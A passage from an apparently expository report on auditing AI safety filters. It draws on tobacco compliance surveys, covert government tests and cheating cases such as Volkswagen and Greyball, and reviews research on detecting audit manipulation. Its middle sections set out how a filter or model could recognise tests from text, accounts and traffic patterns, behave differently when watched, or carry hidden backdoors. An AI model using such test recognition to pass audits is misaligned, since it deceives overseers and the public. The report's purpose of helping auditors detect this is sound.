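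Auditors can reduce these problems by opening accounts weeks in advance, using them for ordinary tasks and spreading the script over several of them. Each account then takes weeks to replace. After Global Witness told Meta which accounts it had used for its tests, Meta banned them for violating its policies. A company needs such details to reply to an audit, so an auditor who plans to test again should keep some accounts out of the first round.

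## Covert testing by regulators

Campaigners and journalists choose their own test cases, so a company can always reply that the cases were unusual. A regulator with a list of everything it regulates can answer that objection by testing a random sample from the list. US states have done this since the 1990s by sending teenagers to try to buy cigarettes from randomly chosen shops.

### The Synar surveys

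Each year, US states send young people into randomly chosen shops to try to buy tobacco. The Synar Amendment of 1992 ties these surveys to federal grants for preventing and treating addiction. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the programme. According to SAMHSA's *About the Synar Amendment and Program*, no more than 20% of a state's shops may fail the test. A state above that limit can lose up to 10% of its grant. SAMHSA told states that a 2019 law had reduced this maximum penalty from 40% and raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21.

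The regulation, reprinted by FindLaw, requires random, unannounced inspections. States may not select shops because of past violations, and the sample must reflect where young people live and where the shops are. SAMHSA's *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program* also requires the list of shops to include at least 80% of those in the state, and inspectors to complete at least 90% of the planned visits.

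The sample also has to be large enough for a one-sided 95% confidence interval whose upper limit is no more than three percentage points above the estimate. The interval is one-sided because the worry is that the true violation rate is higher than the estimate, not lower. For a simple random sample with violation rate *p*, the number of shops needed is

*n* = (1.645 ÷ 0.03)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

At a violation rate of 20%, the required sample is 481 shops. The number of shops in the state hardly changes this. After the usual adjustment for a finite population, a state with 10,000 shops needs about 460 inspections and one with 20,000 needs about 470.

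Indiana's *CSAP-SYNAR REPORT* (2022) shows a typical result. Inspectors completed visits to 392 shops and estimated a violation rate of 11.8%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The upper limit was 14.4%, so Indiana could be fairly confident that it was under the ceiling by this test.

### How random selection turns anecdotes into an estimate

A reporter who finds five shops that sell cigarettes to children has shown that those five do so, but may have tried six shops or 600, and may have started with the ones that local teenagers recommended. In a random sample drawn from a list of shops, every shop has a known chance of selection, so the share of sampled shops that sell to children estimates the share on the whole list.

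Shops don't need to have equal chances of being inspected, as long as the analyst corrects for the differences. Suppose a state has 8,000 city shops and 2,000 rural ones, and inspectors visit 200 of each. If 10% of the city shops and 30% of the rural ones sell to the test buyers, the raw failure rate is 20%. Weighting each group by its share of the state's shops gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.

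The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for error from shops missing from the list. If Indiana's list had left out a fifth of its shops, the most that SAMHSA allows, the statewide rate could have been anywhere from about 9% (if none of the missing shops sold to minors) to 29% (if all of them did).

A regulator could apply the same design to AI by treating the apps that use a provider's filter as the shops. Suppose the regulator obtains a list of 10,000 such apps, draws 460 at random and sends each one three harmful probes that the main model would answer. An app whose filter has a sensitivity of 78% would allow all three about 1% of the time, while an app with no working filter would always allow them. If 5% of the apps had no working filter, the regulator should expect about 28 apps to allow all three probes, including five with working filters that missed all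 three by chance.

That would measure how often developers forget to attach a filter or leave it in a mode that doesn't block, which no test of a single app can do. It would not measure the share of all harmful requests that get through, because nobody has a list of those requests to sample from.

### Test buyers who don't resemble real ones

Even when shops are selected at random, the choice of buyer can bias the results. Synar buyers are usually tidy non-smokers who are unknown to the shop, carry no identification and tell the truth about their age. In *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, Lee, Gregory and colleagues (2016) reviewed ten experiments on how such tests work and concluded that buyers who behaved more like real young smokers were much more likely to get cigarettes.

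DiFranza, Savageau and Bouchard (2001, *Is the standard compliance check protocol a valid measure of the accessibility*) sent two teenagers to try to buy tobacco at each of 160 shops in Massachusetts, within half an hour of each other. One was a non-smoker who followed the standard compliance-check rules, and the other was a smoker who could dress, talk and lie as usual. The odds of a sale were 5.7 times as high for the smoker (95% interval 1.5 to 22).

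SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success* reports a national violation rate of 9.6% in 2018. Multiplying the odds by 5.7 would raise this to about 38%, nearly twice the ceiling. The reported rate understates violations, but by a very uncertain amount, because the interval runs from 14% to 70% and the experiment covered only eight communities.

Clerks also seem more willing to sell cigarettes to teenagers they recognize. Landrine and Klonoff (2003) had teenagers buy sweets or drinks from the same clerk four times before asking for cigarettes on the fifth visit. Among 17-year-olds, 62.5% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 6% under the standard protocol, in which the buyer is a stranger. An AI audit that uses only new accounts similarly leaves established accounts untested, although a long history could make a filter stricter instead of laxer.

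In another experiment in the review, by Levinson, Hendershott and Byers, clerks in Colorado who asked for identification sold cigarettes 1.9% of the time when the buyer had none, and 12.2% of the time when the buyer handed over a genuine card showing that they were under age. The clerks who sold to buyers with a card had carried out the check and ignored the result, much like a filter that detects harm but doesn't block it.

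More elaborate behaviour isn't always more realistic. In a Californian experiment, some buyers brought a fake note saying that the cigarettes were for their father, which cut their odds of a sale by 87%. Clerks mostly laughed at the note. One large experiment found that lying about age raised the odds of a sale about fourfold, but two smaller ones found little or no effect.

Buyers also differ in how often they succeed. In a 1998 experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, three boys followed the same script in Worcester, Massachusetts, and their success rates ranged from 26.5% to 88.4%. A survey with few buyers therefore provides less information than its number of visits suggests. Vermont's *Annual Synar Report* for 2026 lists 65 sales in 775 inspections (8.4%) by 15 young inspectors, an average of about 52 each. By the earlier formula for correlated probes, a correlation of 0.05 between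 visits by the same inspector would make the 775 inspections about as informative as 220 independent ones.

Vermont reports a standard error of zero because it set out to visit every licensed shop instead of a sample. That is correct for sampling error, but the same shop might have acted differently on another day. Levinson and Patnaik tested this in three Colorado counties by visiting shops twice, about three weeks apart. About 16% sold to the test buyer on each visit, but 25.3% sold on at least one of the two. Tobacco 21's *More U.S. stores likely sell cigarettes to minors than reported* describes a later study with six visits per shop, which found that more than half might sell to minors.

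So the 16% and the "more than half" can both be right, because the first estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds and the second estimates the share of shops where a persistent teenager would eventually succeed. A regulator that sets a ceiling for a safety filter would have to specify which measure the ceiling applies to. If users can retry freely, the second is probably closer to the real risk.

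The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended a more standardised protocol, particularly on the ages of test buyers. SAMHSA replied that using only 16- and 17-year-olds would not give a representative measure. According to the GAO's summary of the exchange, SAMHSA preferred buyers aged 14 to 17 who matched real under-age customers in age and gender. Matching test buyers to real customers is the right principle, but the experiments suggest that matching age and gender is not enough.

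Lee and colleagues suspect that fear of entrapment explains much of the artificial behaviour. States wrote their protocols with criminal prosecutions in mind, where a defendant can argue that the tester induced the offence. Lee and colleagues argue that entrapment is less of a problem in administrative enforcement, where the penalty is a warning or a fine and the regulator doesn't have to prove intent. A regulator that can only fine an AI company might likewise have more room than a prosecutor to use persistent or deceptive personas.

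Despite these faults, the surveys are good at showing change. The national violation rate fell from 40.1% in 1997 to 8.5% in 2011. A test that understates the problem can still show that it has shrunk, provided the understatement stays about the same, which it would not if shopkeepers learned to spot the test buyers.

### Small tests that don't generalise

GAO also runs covert tests, with far fewer cases. In *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, Bagdoyan (2025) told Congress how GAO investigators applied for subsidised health insurance under invented identities. In October 2024 they submitted four applications to the federal government's insurance marketplace, which approved all four. For 2025 they prepared 20. They dropped one when a broker stopped responding, and the marketplace approved the other 19. It later cancelled one for missing citizenship documents. The remaining 18 were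 still active in September 2025 and cost over $10,000 a month in subsidies.

GAO states that these results "cannot be generalized to the overall enrollment population". Its investigators used 20 fictitious identities, which were not a random sample, while most real applications come from people who exist. The test therefore provides some evidence about sensitivity, but it can't be used to estimate prevalence, which here is the share of the roughly 19.5 million people enrolled in 2024 who were fraudulent.

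The test is fairly strong evidence of low sensitivity. If the marketplace caught half of applications like these, it would approve 19 in a row only about once in 500,000 attempts. Even allowing for the applications' similarity, a provider of such a system could hardly claim that its checks usually work against a competent fraudster.

A single case can show that a verdict did not depend on the documents cited for it. In one of the 2024 applications, the marketplace wrote that it had verified the applicant's income from submitted documents, but GAO had submitted none. A single failure also disproves any claim that a control always works, and it shows investigators where to look. Two of the four applications got through after brokers telephoned the marketplace's call centre about invalid Social Security numbers, which suggests that the call centre is a weak spot.

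In a similar test of airport checkpoints, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in 2015. The screeners caught about 4%, with a 95% interval that goes up to only about 12%. As with GAO's applicants, the figure applies to people like the testers. Ordinary passengers carrying the same items might well get caught more often, because the testers knew how checkpoints work.

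GAO also checked marketplace data and found over 29,000 Social Security numbers that had been used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2023, about 0.2% of the numbers that received subsidies. Some of those are typing errors, so this isn't a fraud rate either. Still, a covert test showing that a weakness exists and records suggesting that people exploit it are more persuasive together than either is alone.

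### AI agents as shoppers

Covert testing is slow when people do it, and regulators have begun to give some of it to AI agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators work together, describes two examples (DRCF, 2026). Neither tests a safety filter, but the method could be applied to one.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has built an agent that goes through a website as a customer would and records what each page shows. The agent looks for possible breaches such as drip pricing, where a seller shows a low price, then adds compulsory fees on the way to the checkout. The CMA says this work helped it open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 more.

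Those numbers show that the agent finds cases worth pursuing. But readers can't calculate a violation rate from them, because DRCF doesn't report how many businesses the agent visited or how the CMA chose them. The CMA could produce a Synar-style estimate for online shops at little extra cost if it chose the websites at random.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, ran a short pilot that used language models to check websites for "sludge", meaning design that makes it needlessly hard to do something like cancel a subscription. Staff normally do this by clicking through a site themselves. The models could play different kinds of consumer and complete many audits quickly, but they needed careful prompting to give consistent output, misread some web pages, and still needed people to check their results.

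The last caveat matters most when violations are rare, because most of the sites an agent flags may then be innocent, just as most of a filter's denials may be mistaken. To learn what the agent missed, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the sites it passed.

Agents would suit filter audits in some ways, because they can repeat a visit six times as easily as once, stick to a script, and keep many accounts in ordinary use for weeks. But they may behave less like customers than a nervous teenage tester does.

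### Legal powers

A regulator usually needs legal authority to open an account under a false name and to use what it finds. EU product law provides that authority. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and lawful, the power to acquire product samples "under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them to obtain evidence. The EU's AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems and lets the authorities use this power remotely. An official could therefore subscribe to a chatbot as an ordinary customer and test it from an office.

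Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a model when the provider has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, so the provider knows that an evaluation is coming, unlike in covert testing. The access is to the model rather than the consumer app, so the filter on that connection may not be the one that protects the app's users.

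Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has comparable powers over services covered by the Online Safety Act 2023. It can issue a notice demanding information, and can require a company to let it watch remotely while a system runs or the company performs a test. DRCF reports that Ofcom also carries out behavioural audits of sign-up processes, reporting tools and features that affect how long people stay on a service. Ofcom can go through a sign-up page as a user without revealing to the company what it is interested in, as it would by issuing a notice.

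Open and covert powers are most useful together. A regulator could send probes from ordinary accounts, note the exact time of each, and then order the provider to hand over its filter's records for those requests. The records would show whether the filter had run, what score it had given, and whether a person had overruled it. A regulator could have used such records to check TikTok's claim that a moderator had overruled its filter in the South African advertising test.

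### When legality may depend on a safeguard

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. It is easy to apply to an app built and advertised for that purpose, but harder to apply to a general image generator, because any capable one could produce such images if nothing stopped it. The generator's legality may depend on whether its safeguards work, in which case a covert test of them is evidence of whether the product is lawful.

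Synar's 20% ceiling makes clear what counts as failure. If a standard instead uses words such as "reasonable" or "effective", the regulator has to pick a number, and that number determines how much testing is necessary. By the earlier formula, a regulator would need to see a generator refuse 14 randomly chosen abusive prompts in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 20% of such prompts, and 299 in a row to conclude that it fails on less than 1%.

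Failure can be much quicker to establish than compliance. In the first Reuters test, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, which would exceed any limit a regulator is likely to set. The dispute would then be about whether the prompts were fair and whether the images met the legal definition. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so their results alone might not settle whether the definition was met.

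### Illegal test material and unauthorised testers

The reporters could test Grok lawfully because they used photographs of themselves and of colleagues who had agreed. Consent cannot make a similar test lawful for child sexual abuse material. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess such images, including realistic computer-generated ones, so a tester who got past the safeguard would commit an offence. The Canadian chatbot audit left this category out for legal reasons, and most outside audits have to do the same. As a result, the harm that people most want filters to stop is among those with the least independent evidence on how well filters work.

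In November 2025 the UK government announced a way round this legal problem: ministers can authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, to check whether a model can generate abuse images. The scheme covers only a few approved bodies, so a provider could probably guess who the testers are.

Everyone else has to use indirect methods. If a provider lets customers send text to its filter without calling a model, an auditor can check whether the filter denies a written request, and the test produces no image even if the filter allows the request. The auditor would still need legal advice on writing and storing the requests, and the test would cover only the input filter, not filters that examine finished images.

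Terms of service also hinder private auditors. Providers commonly forbid users to open several accounts, automate requests or try to get past safeguards, and a thorough audit may need all three. A company can enforce these terms against an unwelcome auditor, as Meta did when it banned Global Witness's accounts, while inviting in a friendlier one. This gives the company some control over who publishes results.

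The young people in the Synar surveys don't have this problem. Vermont bars minors from buying tobacco, but the state says its law exempts those who do so as part of an inspection. Similar protection for AI auditors who follow agreed rules would let them test without risking their accounts or a lawsuit. Lawmakers would have to decide who qualifies and how to keep attackers from posing as auditors.

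## When the provider can recognise the test

A legal exemption would protect auditors, but a register of approved auditors would tell providers whose traffic to watch for. A filter could then recognise 90% of an auditor's harmful probes as tests, deny those and allow everything else. The auditor would measure a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of zero, even though the filter allowed every harmful request from real users. Harmless controls wouldn't expose the filter, because it would correctly allow them.

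If a filter recognises a share *c* of the harmful probes, then

measured sensitivity = *c* × sensitivity on recognised probes + (1 − *c*) × sensitivity on everything else

Only the last of these rates matters to the public. An imperfect score doesn't show that the provider is honest either. A measured sensitivity of 60% could come from a filter that denies 60% of harmful requests, whether or not they are probes, or from one that recognises 77% of the probes, denies 78% of those and allows all other requests.

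### How a test gives itself away

A provider can sometimes recognise a probe from its text alone. It can store every public test set, along with any private probes it has already received, and compare incoming requests with them. A looser comparison will also catch rewordings.

The provider may also recognise a test from the account. Few ordinary customers ask about nerve agents in their first message from a new account. The payment card, email address or network address may also belong to a university, a newspaper or a regulator.

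A provider can also recognise an audit by its traffic pattern. An auditor may send 400 requests in ten minutes, half of them harmful. If 1% of ordinary requests are harmful and they occur independently, the chance that exactly five of an ordinary account's first ten requests are harmful is about 1 in 40 million. For an auditor who mixes harmful and harmless probes equally, the chance is about 1 in 4, so an auditor is about ten million times as likely as an ordinary user to produce this pattern. Real attackers also send many harmful requests, but they have little reason to pair each one with a harmless near-copy, so the matched controls that make an audit informative also make it easier to recognise.

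Often the provider knows about the test in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) states that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms before an audit.

A filter can treat tests differently without anyone intending to cheat. A provider might reasonably apply stricter thresholds to new accounts, or to accounts that have just had several requests denied. An auditor using such an account would measure a stricter filter than most customers get. Engineers who tune a filter on public test sets can also make its test results differ from its behaviour for customers.

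### Three documented cases

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. The agency's 2015 violation notice listed the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on a test stand.

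The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads and found far more pollution than the laboratory tests had. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* also credits independent analysis with leading the regulators to the software. Measuring the same model of car in two settings was enough to find the discrepancy, without reading any code. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for such devices, and NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely exclusively on laboratory tests.

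A provider can recognise the testers rather than the test conditions, as Uber did. In March 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber used a tool called Greyball in places where officials were posing as ordinary customers to catch its drivers operating without permission. Uber looked for accounts that seemed to belong to these officials, using clues such as repeated opening of the app near government offices and payment cards linked to police credit unions. The app then showed those users cars that didn't exist, or no cars at all. Current and former employees revealed the programme to the newspaper. Uber defended it as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, but soon said it would stop using it against local regulators.

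Internal documents reported by Reuters on 31 December 2025 show that Meta knew Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library as a simple test of how well it dealt with scam ads (carried by Carrier Management, 2025, and at greater length in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. By the end of the effort, they had gone four days without finding any. Meta then extended the tactic to other countries, using keyword lists that were meant, according to one document, to "mimic what regulators may search for".

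Meta denies that this misled anyone. Its spokesperson pointed out that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. That is true, and it makes the case milder than Volkswagen's. But if a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches would find 300, deleting those 300 removes only 3% of the scams but all of the ones the regulators would see. Clean search results are then almost as likely on a platform full of scams as on a clean one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

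No comparable case appears to be publicly known for an AI safety filter, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders might well not have found out yet. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years, although emissions testing was long established and on-road measurements could expose the difference from test results. The Greyball and Meta cases became public through employees and internal documents, not through testing.

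### What theory says about auditing a manipulator

A provider might try to reassure an auditor by giving a reason for each verdict. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that a remote service can always lie in this way. It makes its real decision, constructs an innocent rule that would give the same decision for that one person, and gives that rule as its reason. The explanation fits everything the person can check, so no single explanation can expose the lie.

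If a bouncer gives false reasons for turning people away, those reasons will eventually contradict each other. Campaigners test for discrimination at real clubs by sending people who differ only in skin colour and comparing who gets in. Le Merrer and Trédan show that finding such contradictions in a remote service may take a great many queries. A policy label such as "cyber" on a safety filter's denial can therefore help with diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that the provider applies the same policy to everyone.

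Choosing the queries cleverly may not help much either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a provider that answers the auditor with one model and then switches to another. The new model must repeat the old answers to the auditor's queries but may answer everything else differently. The auditor wants to know how much the rate of a certain answer differs between two groups of inputs. The paper is about unfairness between groups of people, but its result extends to other differences of this form. If the two groups are harmful and harmless inputs, the difference is the filter's discrimination.

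If the provider's models are flexible enough to produce any set of answers, the range of values that remains possible after the audit has a width of

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried)

Discrimination can lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points. Querying 1% of all possible harmful inputs and 1% of all harmless ones narrows that 200-point range to 198 points. The width of the range depends only on the number of queries in each group, so against a provider that can recognise the test, no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling. Even with random sampling, the answers guarantee almost nothing about what the provider will do later.

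The proof depends on how flexible the model is. In experiments on three datasets, a provider using a simple linear model had little room to manipulate the result on the larger datasets, while more flexible models generally gave it more room. Modern AI classifiers are very flexible. The assumption that a provider must repeat its earlier answers also favours the auditor, since a real filter can change with any update.

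In later work, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues let the auditor collect labelled examples and flag a provider whose answers disagree with the labels too often. They prove that if the provider knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep the examples private.

Another approach hides which answers count. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, begin by showing how little a provider has to change. In a fairness audit with 400 queries, split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor already knows the true answers to *k* of the *n* queries, and the provider changes *m* answers, the chance of catching it is

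1 − (1 − *q* × *m* ÷ *n*)ᵏ

where *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise one of these check queries. With five checks and *q* = 0.8, two changes in 400 give a detection probability of only 2%.

Under the paper's protocol, the provider must answer 2,000 queries in advance. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers by a cryptographic method that hides which ones. A provider that wants to be 95% sure of passing can no longer adjust just two answers, because it doesn't know which to adjust. By the paper's formula, it would have to change about 220 of the 2,000, and five checks would catch it 37% of the time.

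These defences suit fairness audits better than filter audits. A provider that hides unfairness has to give some false answers, which the auditor may catch. A filter that recognises the test gives correct verdicts during it, so private labels only confirm its good behaviour. The provider can also switch its filter on for 2,000 queries as easily as for 400. An auditor of a filter therefore has to hide the test itself, which is harder than hiding the labels or the choice of queries.

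A filter could also contain a backdoor, where a secret word or phrase in the input forces a particular verdict while all other verdicts stay accurate. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, try to detect backdoors by asking a classifier to explain its verdict and checking whether the explanation draws on the text. Their method doesn't work on services that return only a verdict, and it is vulnerable to attackers who also manipulate the explanations. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can hide behaviour in it that no practical number of queries will reveal.

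### Comparing an open test with a covert one

The best countermeasure that uses only verdicts is for the auditor to test the filter once in a way the provider can easily recognise and once in a way it can't, then compare the denial rates. The same kind of comparison exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

The auditor writes harmful items in pairs matched on topic and about equally hard to detect, then randomly assigns one item from each pair to the open arm of the test and the other to the covert arm. The arms use different texts because a provider that saw a text in one arm could recognise it in the other. The auditor sends open items from a declared account on its own network, and covert items from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. Both arms should run over the same weeks and use the same product, plan, region and settings. Each arm also needs harmless controls, because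 a provider might be stricter with auditors about everything.

The table gives invented results for 200 harmful and 200 harmless items in each arm.

| | Open arm | Covert arm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items denied | 156 (78%) | 120 (60%) |
| Harmless items denied | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Discrimination | 73 points | 56 points |

The gap in sensitivity is 18 points. If the filter treated both arms alike, the best estimate of its sensitivity would be 276 out of 400, or 69%, and the standard error of the difference would be

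√(0.69 × 0.31 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 4.6 percentage points

The gap is 3.9 standard errors. If the filter had a single sensitivity, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 10,000 audits. The results are at most about 2,100 times as likely under two different sensitivities as under a single one. That maximum assumes sensitivities of exactly 78% and 60%, which the auditor could only have picked after seeing the results.

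An auditor needs far fewer items to detect crude cheating than to detect a subtle difference between the arms. If the open arm shows a sensitivity of 78%, a filter that treats both arms alike would allow ten independent harmful covert items in a row about once in 3.8 million attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 68%, the auditor needs about 310 harmful items in each arm.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only an interface the provider controls cannot detect manipulation that meets the audit's standard, however many queries the auditor sends. This is why the second arm is necessary. Comparing that interface with another source, such as the public app, can reveal the manipulation even if the two wouldn't match perfectly without it.

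Their formula for mismatches carries over to pairs of probes. Let *d* be the share of pairs on which an honest filter gives different verdicts because of the wording, and let *g* be the share of items on which the provider changes the verdict for the auditor. The expected share of pairs with different verdicts is then

*g* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *g*) × *d*

If *d* is 10% and *g* is 20%, the verdicts should differ on 26% of pairs instead of 10%. The auditor can measure *d* by sending some pairs entirely through the covert arm. The auditor should not get *d* from the provider, because a provider who influences it can set it high enough to explain away the manipulation, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove. In their simulation on data about people's incomes, an auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries caught the manipulation 70% of the time, and one who cross-checked about 340 caught it every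 time.

A gap shows that the system treats the two arms differently, but it doesn't prove intent to cheat. Account age alone might explain the gap, as it might have in the test of ChatGPT's parental alerts. To find the cause, the auditor can change one clue at a time. If a covert account's denial rate jumps when it starts sending from the auditor's network and falls again when it stops, the trigger is the network address or something tied to it.

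When there is no gap, the conclusion depends on how well the auditor hid the covert arm. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider recognised all of it. A test-recognising filter would then show no gap at least 10% of the time, and a working filter would almost always show none, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the working filter can't exceed 10, even with a million probes. Starting from odds of 15 to 1 in its favour, as in the earlier table of four hypotheses, the auditor could reach at most 150 to 1. Beyond a certain sample size, the auditor gains more from improving the disguise than from adding probes.

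### Making the covert arm hard to spot

Disguising an audit takes time and a lot of ordinary traffic. If an auditor wants no more than 2% of each account's requests to be harmful, sending 200 harmful requests means also sending 9,800 harmless ones. Spread over 50 accounts, that is four harmful and 196 harmless requests per account, or just over three requests a day for two months. The auditor should open the accounts weeks in advance and give each one its own payment card, network address and writing style. A program can send the requests at random times within normal waking hours, since probes at exact half-hour intervals would stand out.

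The matched controls also need to be spread across accounts and over time. If one account submits a harmful item and another submits its harmless counterpart a week later, neither account's history contains the pairing that could reveal the test.

Some long-time chatbot users will donate their past conversations to an auditor, and these are better than disguised tests. The filter gave its verdicts before anyone had planned the audit, so it could not have recognised a test. Independent reviewers label the requests, and the auditor calculates how many of the harmful ones the filter denied. The auditor can then resubmit some of the harmful requests openly. If the filter originally allowed most of them but now denies most of them, either the provider has improved the filter or the filter treats auditors differently. Sending new test requests covertly can help show which.

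Donated conversations have their own bias, because people who have asked a chatbot for help with a crime are unlikely to volunteer. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 200 harmful requests takes about 20,000 donated conversations. A donated record may also omit the filter's verdict if the app replaced a denied answer with one from another model. The auditor has to protect the volunteers' privacy, but removing personal details can change the text enough to alter the verdict when the auditor resubmits it.

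### Proof that the filter ran

An auditor who can get more than verdicts may not need to disguise the tests. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove that a particular filter ran before a particular answer went out. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose hardware or cloud platform can certify which program is running inside. The developer's AI agent can stay secret, but the filter must be open source.

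The procedure has three parts:

1. The developer puts the filter inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. When the protected area loads this program, it records a measurement, which is a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the code). Changing one line of the code changes the measurement. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the measurement doesn't reveal it.
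2. When a user sends a request, the wrapper runs the agent under the filter and calculates a second hash from the request and the response. The platform then signs a document containing both hashes with a key that the developer doesn't have.
3. The user checks the signature against the platform's published key, calculates the expected measurement from the public code, and hashes the request and the response to see whether they match the document.

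Jin and colleagues built this on Amazon's cloud and tried to cheat it. They changed a line of the filter's code ten times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the user's check caught every attempt. Running inside the protected area made the filter and the agent 25–38% slower. The signed document took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.005 seconds to check. The server they used cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent.

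A rule that switches the filter on only for auditors would be hard to hide in the wrapper, because it would be visible in the public code and secretly adding it would change the measurement. But the guarantee covers only responses that come with a valid proof. In the demonstration, users request the proof through the chat, so a dishonest developer could in principle send only those requests through the protected system and let all others bypass it. To prevent this, customers' software would have to require a proof with every response and reject any response without one.

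The proof also doesn't show that the filter is accurate. The filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones. Because the code is public, a malicious developer can practise getting harmful answers past the filter. Jin and colleagues also ran Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the proof covered how the measured program made the call, but the user still had to trust the service that answered it. They warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

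### Access to the provider's systems

Attestation requires the provider to rebuild part of its service, but the provider could let auditors inside instead. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access covers surrounding information, such as source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

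Two arguments about black-box audits apply directly to filters. The first is that an auditor with black-box access to a product cannot study its input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. The second is that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor may need a filter's source code to find out whether it recognises tests. A line of code that checks for the auditor's network address is easy to read but very hard to infer from verdicts. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That is often reasonable for ordinary error rates, since nobody can read a classifier's sensitivity off its code, but not for test recognition.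 If the filter treats tests differently because of its classifier's learned weights, the code alone won't reveal it, and the auditor needs white-box access as well.

Companies also worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through restricted interfaces that don't let them copy the model, in secure rooms on the company's premises, or under legal duties of confidentiality like those of auditors in other industries.

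Two leading AI companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

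An evaluator with this kind of access could look for rules that treat some accounts differently, if their remit includes the runtime filter. But the company still knows who the evaluators are and runs the systems they inspect. Inside access, like a regulator's power to demand the filter's records, therefore works best alongside covert probes from outside.

### Verifying a classifier mathematically

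An auditor with access to a classifier's weights can try to prove something about a whole region of inputs instead of testing them one by one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this for three toxic-text filters they had trained, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

A classifier of this kind turns each text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit *lᵢ* and an upper limit *uᵢ* for each number. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight *wᵢ*, adds the results and adds a constant *b*. The lowest total anywhere in the box is therefore

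sum of the smaller of *wᵢlᵢ* and *wᵢuᵢ* for each number, plus *b*

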